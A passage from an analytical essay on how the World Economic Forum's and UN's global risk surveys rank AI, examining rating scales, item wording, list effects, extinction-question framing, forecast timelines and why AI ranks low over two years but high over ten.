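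Krisper's objection applies to the Forum's averages as well as to matrices. Ratings such as 1 to 7 form an ordinal scale, which puts answers in order but does not fix the distances between them. The step from 6 to 7 may not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2, so adding or multiplying the ratings has no defined meaning. In the example with 100 respondents, counting the top rating as 20 instead of 7 would keep each respondent's answers in the same order, but it would raise risk A's mean from 3.32 to 4.36 and move that risk from last place to first.

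People also use the same scale differently. Krisper notes that respondents tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which pushes the averages closer together. Ball and Watt (2013) found in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* that different assessors gave the same hazard in public leisure activities vastly different ratings, which remained widely scattered even after long reflection. They traced the differences to people's worldviews and beliefs. A large panel can average out careless answers, but its average still depends on which worldviews are most common among its members.

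### The case for simple scales

Some defenders of matrices value the discussion more than the score. Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but argues that they encourage robust discussion, make priorities somewhat more consistent and produce timely results in a workshop. This is a good defence of a matrix that colleagues fill in together. It applies much less to the GRPS, because respondents complete the form separately and never have to explain their scores to people who disagree.

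Sutherland and colleagues note that most critiques concern the mathematics of quantitative matrices, and that researchers have rarely tested how well people understand matrices of any kind. They ran two randomised experiments on hypothetical flood risks, with 2,699 participants in total. Matrices did not always work better than a short text. People understood them better when the labels showed the true size of the steps, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The experiments tested whether readers understood a matrix, not whether its ratings were right, so they address only part of Cox's case.

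Speed and breadth are stronger arguments for global surveys. The UN told respondents that its form would take about 25 minutes and required no specialised knowledge of any risk. They gave 84 answers on timing, likelihood and severity, three for each of the 28 risks, before they reached the questions on connections and preparedness. Estimating careful probabilities for a range of outcomes would take far longer, and people drop out of long surveys. Of the 1,302 people who answered the Forum's opening question, only 928 answered the one on the general outlook for the world.

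A common scale also lets organisers compare very different dangers. The Cabinet Office gives this as a reason for its five-point scores, and the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes matrices as a quick way to direct attention to the most significant issues. For setting an agenda, a rough list with input from a thousand people in many fields may be more useful than precise estimates from a few specialists.

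Krisper would replace matrices with ranges and probabilities. Cox concludes only that users should treat matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them. Probabilities of an AI catastrophe would also rest on judgement, because there is no record of past cases. But they make disagreement visible, since an estimate of 0.4% clearly conflicts with one of 3%.

The Forum states in its preface that it does not offer predictions, so it is unfair to treat a rank as a failed forecast. But the preface also calls geoeconomic confrontation "the most severe risk over the next two years" without adding that this is the panel's perception, and readers can easily take that as a finding about the world. They cannot infer from AI's 30th place, for instance, how bad the worst outcome would be.

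### Changes to the Forum's questions

The Forum has asked about severity in at least three ways since 2016, which makes it hard to follow a risk over time. According to Zurich, the insurance group that helped produce the report, respondents to the 2016 survey rated likelihood from 1 to 7 and impact separately from 1 to 5. Readers could therefore tell an unlikely disaster from a likely nuisance, which they can't do with the current single rating.

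For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022*, respondents chose nine of 37 risks and ranked them by potential damage over ten years. The most severe risk received nine points, the next eight, and so on. The Forum replaced its 1-to-5 rating scale with this system so that respondents could answer with more confidence. It also defined a global risk more loosely, as one that could significantly harm several countries or industries.

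Under the points system, a risk that all 100 respondents placed tenth would score nothing, while one that eight of them placed first and nobody else chose would score 72. Under the current averages, the first risk could easily rank higher. The change of method could therefore move a risk many places between editions without anyone changing their opinion.

The survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) already used today's ratings from 1 to 7 over two and ten years, but its question about the coming year still let respondents choose up to five risks from a separate list of 20. The next edition limited them to one risk from the main list. A risk that was everybody's fifth choice would have scored 100% under the earlier rule and 0% under the later one.

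The 2025 and 2026 editions are the first two in a row to use the same rules for both questions. AI entered the top ten risks for the coming year in the 2026 edition. The change of panel could have contributed to that rise, but the counting method could not, because it stayed the same. Severity ranks are comparable back to 2024, apart from changes to the list of risks. AI's current rank is not comparable with the technology rankings of 2016, because respondents were answering different questions.

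## How the wording and the list of risks affect AI's place

Two respondents with the same opinion of AI can rate it differently if they disagree about what the survey's label for it covers. The Forum and the UN also list many of the harms AI could cause as separate risks, so respondents have to decide which harms still count under the AI item.

### What the AI items cover

The World Economic Forum defines "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as "intended or unintended negative consequences" of advances in AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. The UN similarly defines "Negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies" as adverse effects on societies and ecosystems, and adds four examples: inequality, bias, conflicts and misinformation.

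Neither definition sets a threshold of harm or includes a loss of human control over AI. One respondent may think of recruitment software that discriminates against women, a second may think of mass unemployment, and a third of human extinction. If they answer 3, 5 and 7, their average of 5 looks like moderate concern, even though all three might agree about how bad each outcome would be.

The UN's label also covers other new technologies, although its definition describes only AI and related capabilities. The Forum's respondents rated those technologies separately, placing them 25th over ten years and AI 5th. If the UN's respondents were also much less worried about them than about AI, the combined label may have lowered AI's rank.

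The World Economic Forum is much more specific about AI in the "AI at large" chapter of its 2026 report, which covers three groups of risks. The first concerns jobs. In the worst case, productivity and unemployment rise together. The Forum cites one estimate that the world will gain a net 78 million jobs by 2030, and another that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years. The second group includes a loss of purpose among people without work and a breakdown of agreement on basic facts. The third group is military and includes the risk that an AI system misidentifies a threat and escalates a conflict.

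The chapter also describes a loss of control to AI systems as "the ultimate threat" to societies, and gives two ways it could happen. In the first, taken from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI takes over one function after another until people have little influence over the economy, culture or government, even without a sudden leap in its abilities. In the second, taken from a 2024 commentary by RAND, an American research organisation, AI systems carry out AI research. The Forum warns that technology companies could then stop understanding how their own systems work, and that faster progress would leave less time to develop safeguards.

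The panel answered before the Forum published this chapter, and the survey did not ask about gradual disempowerment or automated AI research.

### AI harms under other headings

Many of the harms in that chapter also fall under other items on the Forum's list. The table gives the results for AI and five of these items on the question about the most likely crisis in 2026.

| Item | Example of a harm AI could cause or worsen | Votes | Rank |
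|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | Fabricated videos of politicians | 7% | 5th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | None given in the definition | 4% | 8th |
| Cyber insecurity | Automated hacking and fraud | 3% | 9th |
| Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment | Jobs lost to automation | 2% | 11th |
| Concentration of strategic resources and technologies | A few companies or states controlling the best AI | 2% | 12th |
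| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | Help with making a dangerous pathogen | 1% | 22nd |

Each respondent had only one vote, so those worried about AI may have been split among several items. Together, the six items received about 19%, slightly more than the 18% for geoeconomic confrontation, which came first. That total greatly overstates concern about AI, because propaganda, hacking and biological weapons all existed long before it. But suppose a third of those who chose misinformation or cyber insecurity were mainly worried about AI's role in those risks. If they had voted for AI instead, AI's share would have risen to about 7%, level with societal polarization in 4th place.

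For severity, however, respondents rate each item separately, so giving misinformation a 7 does not stop anyone from giving AI a 7 too. The other items lower AI's rating only if respondents count some of AI's harms under them, such as fabricated videos under misinformation, and rate AI on the harms that remain.

The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranks 30th in the two-year ranking because respondents see its risks as "still relatively distant" or as part of more current risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. Both explanations are plausible, but the ranking cannot show which is right. The second cannot by itself explain why AI ranks so much higher in the ten-year ranking, since respondents used the same list for both. It could if they expected harms that fit no other item, such as a loss of control, to arrive later.

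AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers shows how little may remain for the AI item. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The five that most often received "substantial" or "extreme" concern were:

- the spread of false information (86%)
- large-scale manipulation of public opinion (79%)
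- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%)
- worsening economic inequality (71%)

The Forum's list has another item that fits each of these concerns. The first two fit under misinformation and the third under biological weapons, and the list has separate items for inequality and for censorship and surveillance. A respondent who shared the researchers' concerns and put each under its closest heading would have much less left to rate under AI.

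The UN also lists misinformation, inequality and war as separate risks, although it gives all three as examples of harm AI can cause. It has separate items for cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and technology-driven concentration of power as well. Its examples may encourage respondents to count some harms twice, which would raise AI's score.

Changes to the World Economic Forum's list suggest that moving a harm from one item to another can affect the rankings. For its 2025 edition, the Forum moved cybercrime from the cyber item to one called "Crime and illicit economic activity (incl. cyber)". For the 2026 edition, it moved cybercrime back to "Cyber insecurity". The crime item fell 14 places in the ten-year ranking, more than any other risk, and cyber insecurity entered the top ten for the coming year. The panel had also changed, so the new definitions may explain only part of these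 shifts. But AI's rank could also depend on whether respondents count harms such as fabricated videos or automated hacking under AI or under another item.

### What experiments on lists have found

Psychologists have studied such effects since the 1970s. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. Its branches covered the battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and vandalism, plus "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems", and 39% to the starting system, ignition and vandalism combined.

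Another group saw the diagram without those three branches. They should have attributed about 46.8% of failures to "all other problems", which now included the missing causes, but on average they attributed only 14%. Experienced mechanics also overlooked missing branches. People also gave a cause more total weight when the diagram split it into two branches.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself, so a more detailed description of the same event can seem more likely. In one experiment, some people put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. Others judged the components separately, giving 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes. These add up to 73%, although they describe the same deaths. Tversky and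 Koehler found that dividing an event in this way, which they call "unpacking", raises its judged probability, and that unpacking the alternatives lowers it.

The number of categories also affects how likely people judge each one to be. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal chance and then adjust too little for what they know. Their judgments therefore shift with the way possibilities are divided into categories, an effect called partition dependence. For example, someone estimating the chance that Sunday will be the hottest day of the week may start from 50% if asked whether it will be, because they think of two possibilities, yes and no. They may start from 14% if asked which day will be hottest, because there are seven possibilities.

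Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found that the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it also affected leading experts in decision analysis. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) found similar effects when people divided money or chose from a menu, and these were weaker among people with relevant experience. AI specialists may therefore be less influenced by the layout of a list than other panel members are. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which repeated an experiment of the Sunday type, supports partition dependence but found that it depended more on context than expected.

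The likely effect on AI's place depends on the question. In the Forum's vote, a respondent with no strong opinion might start by giving each of the 33 risks a 3% chance of being the most likely crisis. If the Forum replaced its AI item with three, for misuse, accidents and loss of control, the list would have 35 items and that respondent would start by giving the three a combined 8.6%. AI would probably receive more votes in total, but the Forum ranks items individually, so each of the three could still finish below AI's current 8th place. A broader AI item that also covered misinformation and cyberattacks would probably rank higher than AI does now.

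Severity ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total, so partition dependence applies to them less directly than the work on unpacking and missing branches does. The Forum's current definition gives no examples of harm. If it included engineered pandemics and loss of control, more respondents would think of them, and AI's rating would probably rise. However, Steven Sloman and colleagues found in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking* (2004) that unusual examples can make an event seem less likely, so respondents who consider loss of control far-fetched might lower their ratings.

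The UN's examples, such as bias and misinformation, may raise AI's likelihood rating because they are already common, and lower its severity rating because they are much less severe than extinction. The UN multiplies the two ratings, so the examples could move AI's overall rank up or down.

All these predictions come from studies of other subjects, such as car repairs, causes of death and the weather, and mostly from judgments of probability rather than ratings from 1 to 7. Neither the Forum nor the UN reports testing its AI item with different wordings. The Forum could easily do so by randomly showing half its panel the current definition and the other half a version that includes loss of control. With about 550 people in each half, and ratings that vary by about 1.5 points around the average, it could detect a difference of roughly 0.2 points, which is enough to move a typical risk by about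 two places.

### Different wordings of the extinction question

AI Impacts tested different wordings in its 2023 survey of AI researchers by giving each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
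|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question covers only one of the ways AI advances could lead to this outcome, so its probability cannot be higher than that of the first. Yet its median was twice as high. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error. The smaller 2022 survey also produced medians of 5% and 10%. Support theory could explain the gap, because the second question names a specific cause, which may make the outcome easier to imagine.

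The median doubled from 5% to 10%, which makes the effect look larger than it was, as the mean rose by only about a fifth. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median that far.

The 100-year limit made even less difference, leaving the median unchanged and lowering the mean by 1.8 points. Perhaps most respondents thought that any such disaster caused by AI would happen within a century. They may also have paid little attention to the limit.

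The same researchers gave lower estimates when they had to consider good outcomes too. In a separate question, they assumed that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, even though this category is at least as broad as extinction and respondents had to assume very powerful AI. Both theories predict a lower figure here, because the question unpacks the alternatives to disaster and because an equal split among five outcomes starts from 20%, compared with 50% for a yes-or-no question.

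Wording had a much larger effect on the researchers' forecasts of when AI would overtake people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. For every *occupation*, the forecast reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap of almost 70 years, but they note that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and that the one about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

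A comparison between separate surveys is much harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard University answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' first extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. But the audience had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced in the more than two years since the earlier survey. The question also included the word "unimpeded" in brackets, and people chose a range instead of typing a number. Any of these differences could have raised the estimates. AI Impacts' own comparison is better evidence about wording because its respondents came from the same pool and answered at the same time.

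### Percentages or "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its tournament. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and 5% for extinction from any cause. These figures were close to those of the superforecasters and experts.

The institute then asked members of the same group again, but first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X chance" of extinction. The median was now 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for all causes.

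The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from a 2% chance of extinction to 1 in 30 million. In a population of eight billion, a 2% chance means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

The institute changed the answer format and the examples at the same time, so the result does not show how much each contributed. Respondents had also answered before, and some may have taken the list of rare events as a hint that their first estimates were too high. To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign respondents to four groups, one for each format with and without examples.

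A follow-up suggests that some respondents were not estimating a specific number. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the institute's research director, Karger says that when the team removed the rarest examples and asked again, several respondents chose the lowest probability remaining on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was extremely unlikely, in which case their answers depended on which examples they saw.

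Asking for percentages can inflate estimates of very small risks. Most people rarely deal with chances below 1%, so they may write 1% or 2% to mean "very unlikely" without considering anything smaller. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. As he recalls, she called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

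People can check whether either answer fits their other beliefs by breaking the forecast into steps. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity this century, and a 10% chance that people then lose control of it. To reach an overall answer of 1 in 30 million, they would have to believe that such a loss of control leads to extinction only once in 1.5 million cases. To reach 2%, they would have to believe it does so in 40% of cases. Few people who accept the first two numbers would defend 1 in 1.5 million, but someone who thinks the earlier steps are almost impossible could consistently give the lower overall answer.

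Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as the approximate answer. One guess proves little, but researchers can test answer formats in a similar way, using rare events with known frequencies. Karger said in 2024 that early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate forecasts. A format that works well for such events may not work for an event that has never happened.

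At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" test on superforecasters or AI experts. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' expertise and mathematical training may make them less vulnerable to the effect. They also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, so further examples would be unlikely to reduce their estimates drastically. But even a much weaker effect would matter. If the format reduced the AI experts' median of 3% by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the factor for the public, the median would fall to 1 in 20,000.

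A similar dispute concerns the institute's monthly panel of AI experts. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites the public survey in criticizing the wording of the panel's questions. The panel gave a 28% chance to a slow-progress scenario in which AI is useful but not transformative. If members were given three scenarios, an equal split would have put 33% on each, so partition dependence could have influenced the result.

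Neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is a reliable measure of what the public believes about AI, let alone of the danger itself. Respondents were much more consistent in how they compared AI with other risks. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes of extinction in the percentage format and 50% in the "1 in X" format. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough share, but the shares barely changed while the estimates fell several hundred thousandfold. Respondents may have a fairly stable sense of how AI compares with other dangers even when they cannot give a stable estimate of its risk.

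## Why AI ranks low over two years and high over ten

The World Economic Forum's panel gave AI an average severity rating of 3.50 for the next two years, which placed it 30th, and 5.28 for the next ten, which placed it 5th. About 9% of respondents rated it 6 or 7 for the two-year period, and about half did for the ten-year period.

### AI's own score and its rivals' scores

A risk can climb a ranking because its own score rises or because other risks' scores fall. Geoeconomic confrontation ranked 1st over two years but 19th over ten. The World Economic Forum reports that it was the only risk respondents expected to become less severe, with its average score dropping from about 5 to 4.57.

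Over two years, 29 risks ranked above AI. Over ten years, AI passed 25 of them because its score rose by more than theirs did, not because geoeconomic confrontation's score dropped. If AI had kept its two-year score of 3.50, all 29 would still have ranked above it, because geoeconomic confrontation fell only to 4.57 and none of the others fell. AI's ten-year score was also higher than geoeconomic confrontation's two-year score, so it would have passed that risk even without the drop.

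Biodiversity loss had the largest rise in score, although it climbed 24 places in the ranking, from 26th to 2nd, while AI climbed 25.

The World Economic Forum had already reported similar ranks for AI in 2024 and 2025, before the 2026 edition.

| Edition | Risks on the list | AI over two years | AI over ten years | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 34 | 29th | 6th | 23 |
| 2025 | 33 | 31st | 6th | 25 |
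| 2026 | 33 | 30th | 5th | 25 |

In the 2025 edition, every risk scored higher over ten years than over two, and AI still climbed 25 places, so AI can make this jump without other risks' scores falling. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) shows an earlier sign of the same pattern. In 2022, a broader item on harm from technological advances ranked 8th over ten years but was outside the two-year top ten. The Forum used a different method that year, so the comparison is only rough.

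### Do respondents expect the harm later?

The simplest explanation is that respondents expect most of the harm from AI to come after 2028. The Forum suggests this, but it did not ask respondents when each risk would cause harm.

In its 2024 survey, the United Nations asked respondents when each risk would have a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity. The options were "currently occurring", 1–7 years, 8–15 years, 16–25 years and after 2050. For AI and frontier technologies, 42% chose 1–7 years (2025 to 2031), the highest share of any risk for that period and just ahead of a new pandemic at 41%.

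AI came first for 2025 to 2031 because many respondents thought its harm was close but had not yet begun, not because they expected it sooner than any other harm. For misinformation, 84% said the harm was already happening, which left at most 16% to choose that period.

The 42% is also compatible with AI's rank of only 17th for importance, because the importance score does not account for timing. Someone could expect significant harm from AI by 2031 and still consider pollution more likely and more severe.

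The UN's answers fit the Forum's two rankings reasonably well. If the dates expected by the 42% were spread evenly over the seven years, about 12% of respondents would expect the harm to begin in any two-year period within them. A ten-year period starting in 2026 would include most of the 42% and some of those who chose a later date. But the UN did not publish the share who thought AI was already causing such harm, and those respondents would have reason to rate AI highly over two years too.

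The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI experts and forecasters, for the round that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. Multiplying these figures gives a rough overall chance of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Such an event would fall far short of a global catastrophe, but the forecasts support the view that serious harm is much more likely within ten years than within two.

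The Forum's earlier rankings fit this explanation less well. AI has stayed between 29th and 31st in the two-year ranking, but if respondents in 2023 had expected harm at a fixed date, that date would now be more than two years closer and AI should have started to climb. Perhaps they expected the harm late in the decade, or AI's two-year score did rise but other risks rose as well. Many respondents may also take "ten years" to mean "the distant future", whichever year they answer in.

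### Do distant risks seem more abstract?

Construal-level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, offers a reason why distance in time might itself change a rating. According to the theory, people think about distant events in terms of their general features and near events in terms of practical details. In experiments that Liberman and Trope published in 1998, people gave more weight to how desirable an outcome was, and less to how feasible it was, when choosing for the distant future than when choosing for the near future.

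If the theory applies to AI, a respondent considering the next two years would think about particular products, laws and companies, and about what would have to go wrong. When considering the next ten years, the same person may think of "powerful AI" in general and pay less attention to the obstacles. The rating would then rise even if the respondent had no definite view about when the harm would come.

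The theory does not clearly predict a higher rating, though. Cheryl Wakslak and Trope reported in 2009 that people in a more abstract frame of mind judged events less likely. Abstract thinking could therefore make an AI disaster seem both worse and less likely. Because the Forum combines severity and likelihood in one rating, the two effects could cancel out.

To change AI's rank, abstraction would also have to affect AI more than other risks. There is some evidence that it does, since the Forum lists other frontier technologies, which are also new and unfamiliar, among the risks with the largest increases in score. However, the largest increase was for biodiversity loss, which scientists have measured for decades. It resembles AI mainly in that respondents may expect the damage to grow over time. None of these studies tested ratings of global risks, and the Forum's data don't directly show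 that abstraction affects them, so it remains only a possible contributor.

### Does the longer period invite worst cases?

More can change in ten years than in two, especially in a fast-developing technology. A respondent who sees little chance of extreme outcomes by 2028 may find many of them conceivable by 2036, and may rate one of those instead of the most likely outcome. The World Economic Forum's phrase "likely impact" does not clearly rule this out. In 2024, the Forum said that AI's rise in the ranking probably reflected the "systemic or even existential nature" of its risks.

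A small group thinking about extinction could not have produced the whole increase. If 10% of respondents had raised their rating from 3.5 to 7 and nobody else had changed theirs, the average would have risen by only 0.35 points. For it to rise by 1.78 points, about half the panel would have had to make the same change. So if worst cases explain the increase, a large part of the panel must have had them in mind.

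The panel's answers about the general outlook suggest that thoughts of an AI catastrophe did not drive the ten-year severity ratings. Asked about technology over the next ten years, 18% chose one of the two mildest descriptions, a larger share than for any other category. If respondents had been thinking of a catastrophe, fewer should have chosen those descriptions. But some may have been thinking mainly of technologies other than AI that they expected to be harmless.

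Geoeconomic confrontation scores lower over ten years than over two, which points to another ambiguity in the question. A ten-year period includes its first two years, so the total harm over ten years cannot be smaller than the harm over two. Respondents who lowered their rating must have been rating something else, such as the risk's severity in ten years' time or in an average year. Someone who takes the question to be about conditions in 2036 would have good reason to rate AI much higher for the longer period, since AI will probably be far more capable by then.

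The best supported of these explanations is that respondents expect AI's harms to come later, because the dates given by both the UN's respondents and the forecasting panel fit it. Respondents may also think more abstractly or focus more on worst cases when they look ten years ahead, but the Forum's survey cannot separate these effects. An organiser could do so by asking separately about the most likely harm and the worst plausible harm.

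### When experts expect transformative AI

If the worst outcomes depend on transformative AI, a survey's time horizon matters a lot. A two-year period starting in December 2026 ends in December 2028, and a ten-year period ends in December 2036.

In its April and May 2026 round, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

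The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The experts' figures imply an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 25%) and 40% by 2050. The chance within the Forum's ten-year horizon is therefore below 20%, and most of the probability falls later.

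A question about AI's impact in the same round comes closer to the definition of transformative AI. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as agriculture, and another 11% that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. The combined 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040 is higher than the chance implied for AGI by 2039. Some experts may expect AI to transform the world before it meets the strict definition of AGI. The 35% is also an average, while the AGI figure comes from medians.

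Other forecasters expect much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a survey on progress in 2025 gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts an earlier milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

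| Forecasters | Milestone | Median date | Within two years? | Within ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | No | No |
| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | 2047, if before 2100 | No | No |
| AI Futures Project survey, 2025 | Better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 | No | Yes |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automation of software engineering at an AI company | Mid-2028 | Yes | Yes |

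The panel's dates may be too late. In the spring round, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the round had closed, the testing organisation METR reported a result of 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that by November 2026 some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, though that is an early possibility rather than a median forecast.

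Forecasts of AGI have also tended to stay about the same number of years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2047, and leaves open whether this reflects real progress or forecasters' old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years in the future. The 2047 forecast was made in 2023 and the expert panel's median forecast of 2050 was made in 2026, so both put AGI 24 years away. The two groups answered different questions, so the match may be a coincidence.

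A Forum respondent who shared the panel's view would not expect transformative AI in either period. To rate AI highly over ten years, they would have to worry about harm from less advanced systems, such as unemployment or misinformation, or about the smaller chance that transformative AI arrives early. Someone who expects human-level AI by 2030 has a much stronger reason to rate AI low over two years and high over ten.

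### Converting a risk from one period to another

Most estimates of catastrophic AI risk run to 2100, so comparing them with the Forum's rankings requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 5%. Spread evenly over the 74 years from 2026, that is about 0.068% a year, or about 0.14% over two years and 0.7% over ten.

A person who takes catastrophic AI risk seriously could therefore still rate AI's severity as low over the next two years, even though a 0.14% chance that a tenth of humanity dies amounts to about 1.1 million expected deaths.

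Scaling a risk in proportion to time works well for small risks but fails for large ones. Multiplying a 20% risk over ten years by 7.4 would give an impossible 148% over 74 years. The correct method is to multiply the chances of avoiding the catastrophe in each period. If the risk is the same in every decade, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe for 74 years is 0.8 to the power of 7.4, or about 19%, which leaves a risk of about 81%. For a 5% risk by 2100, this method gives almost the same results as simple division.

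An even spread is probably unrealistic if the danger depends on transformative AI. Suppose instead that the risk begins only when such AI arrives, with the whole 5% spread evenly over the next ten years. The table shows how much of it would fall within each period, starting from the start of 2026.

| Arrival of transformative AI | Risk over two years | Risk over ten years | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
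| No fixed date, even spread | 0.14% | 0.7% | 5% |
| Start of 2027 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Start of 2030 | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Start of 2035 | 0% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Start of 2050 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

If transformative AI arrives in 2030, for example, the ten-year period includes six of the ten dangerous years and therefore 6/10 of the 5% risk, or 3%. The two-year period ends before the dangerous years begin, so it includes none of that risk.

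Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to arrival in 2027, 30% to 2030 and 60% to 2050. Their two-year risk is 0.1 × 0.5%, or 0.05%. Their ten-year risk is 0.1 × 4.5% + 0.3 × 3%, or 1.35%, which is 27 times as high. If the risk were spread evenly over time, the ten-year risk would be only five times as high. So when the danger is concentrated after an uncertain arrival date, the ten-year risk can be far higher than the two-year risk, even if the risk for the century is the same.

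The expert panel's forecasts show a weaker version of this effect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the median forecasts for the same dates were 1%, 5% and 10%.

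If the risk is spread evenly between those dates and counted from mid-2026, it is about 0.04% over two years and 0.3% over ten in the slow scenario, and about 0.4% and 2% in the rapid one. Moving from the slow scenario to the rapid one multiplies the two-year risk by about twelve. Extending the period from two years to ten multiplies the risk by about nine in the slow scenario and five in the rapid one.

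A short horizon can also delay a warning. If transformative AI arrived at the start of 2030 and the danger followed, a perfectly informed panel answering a two-year question would report no catastrophic risk from AI until 2028. Governments that waited for AI to rise in the two-year ranking would have at most two years to prepare before the danger began.

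## How recent and memorable events move the rankings

AI's positions in the Forum's severity rankings have hardly changed since the 2024 edition, but other risks have risen or fallen many places within a few years, often around the time of a war or a financial crash. Panels may be learning from these events, or they may be overrating risks that are fresh in their minds.

### Judging by what comes to mind

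In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads people when something other than frequency makes examples memorable.

In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But people find it easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 chose the first position for most of the letters. Paying people for accuracy in another version made no difference.

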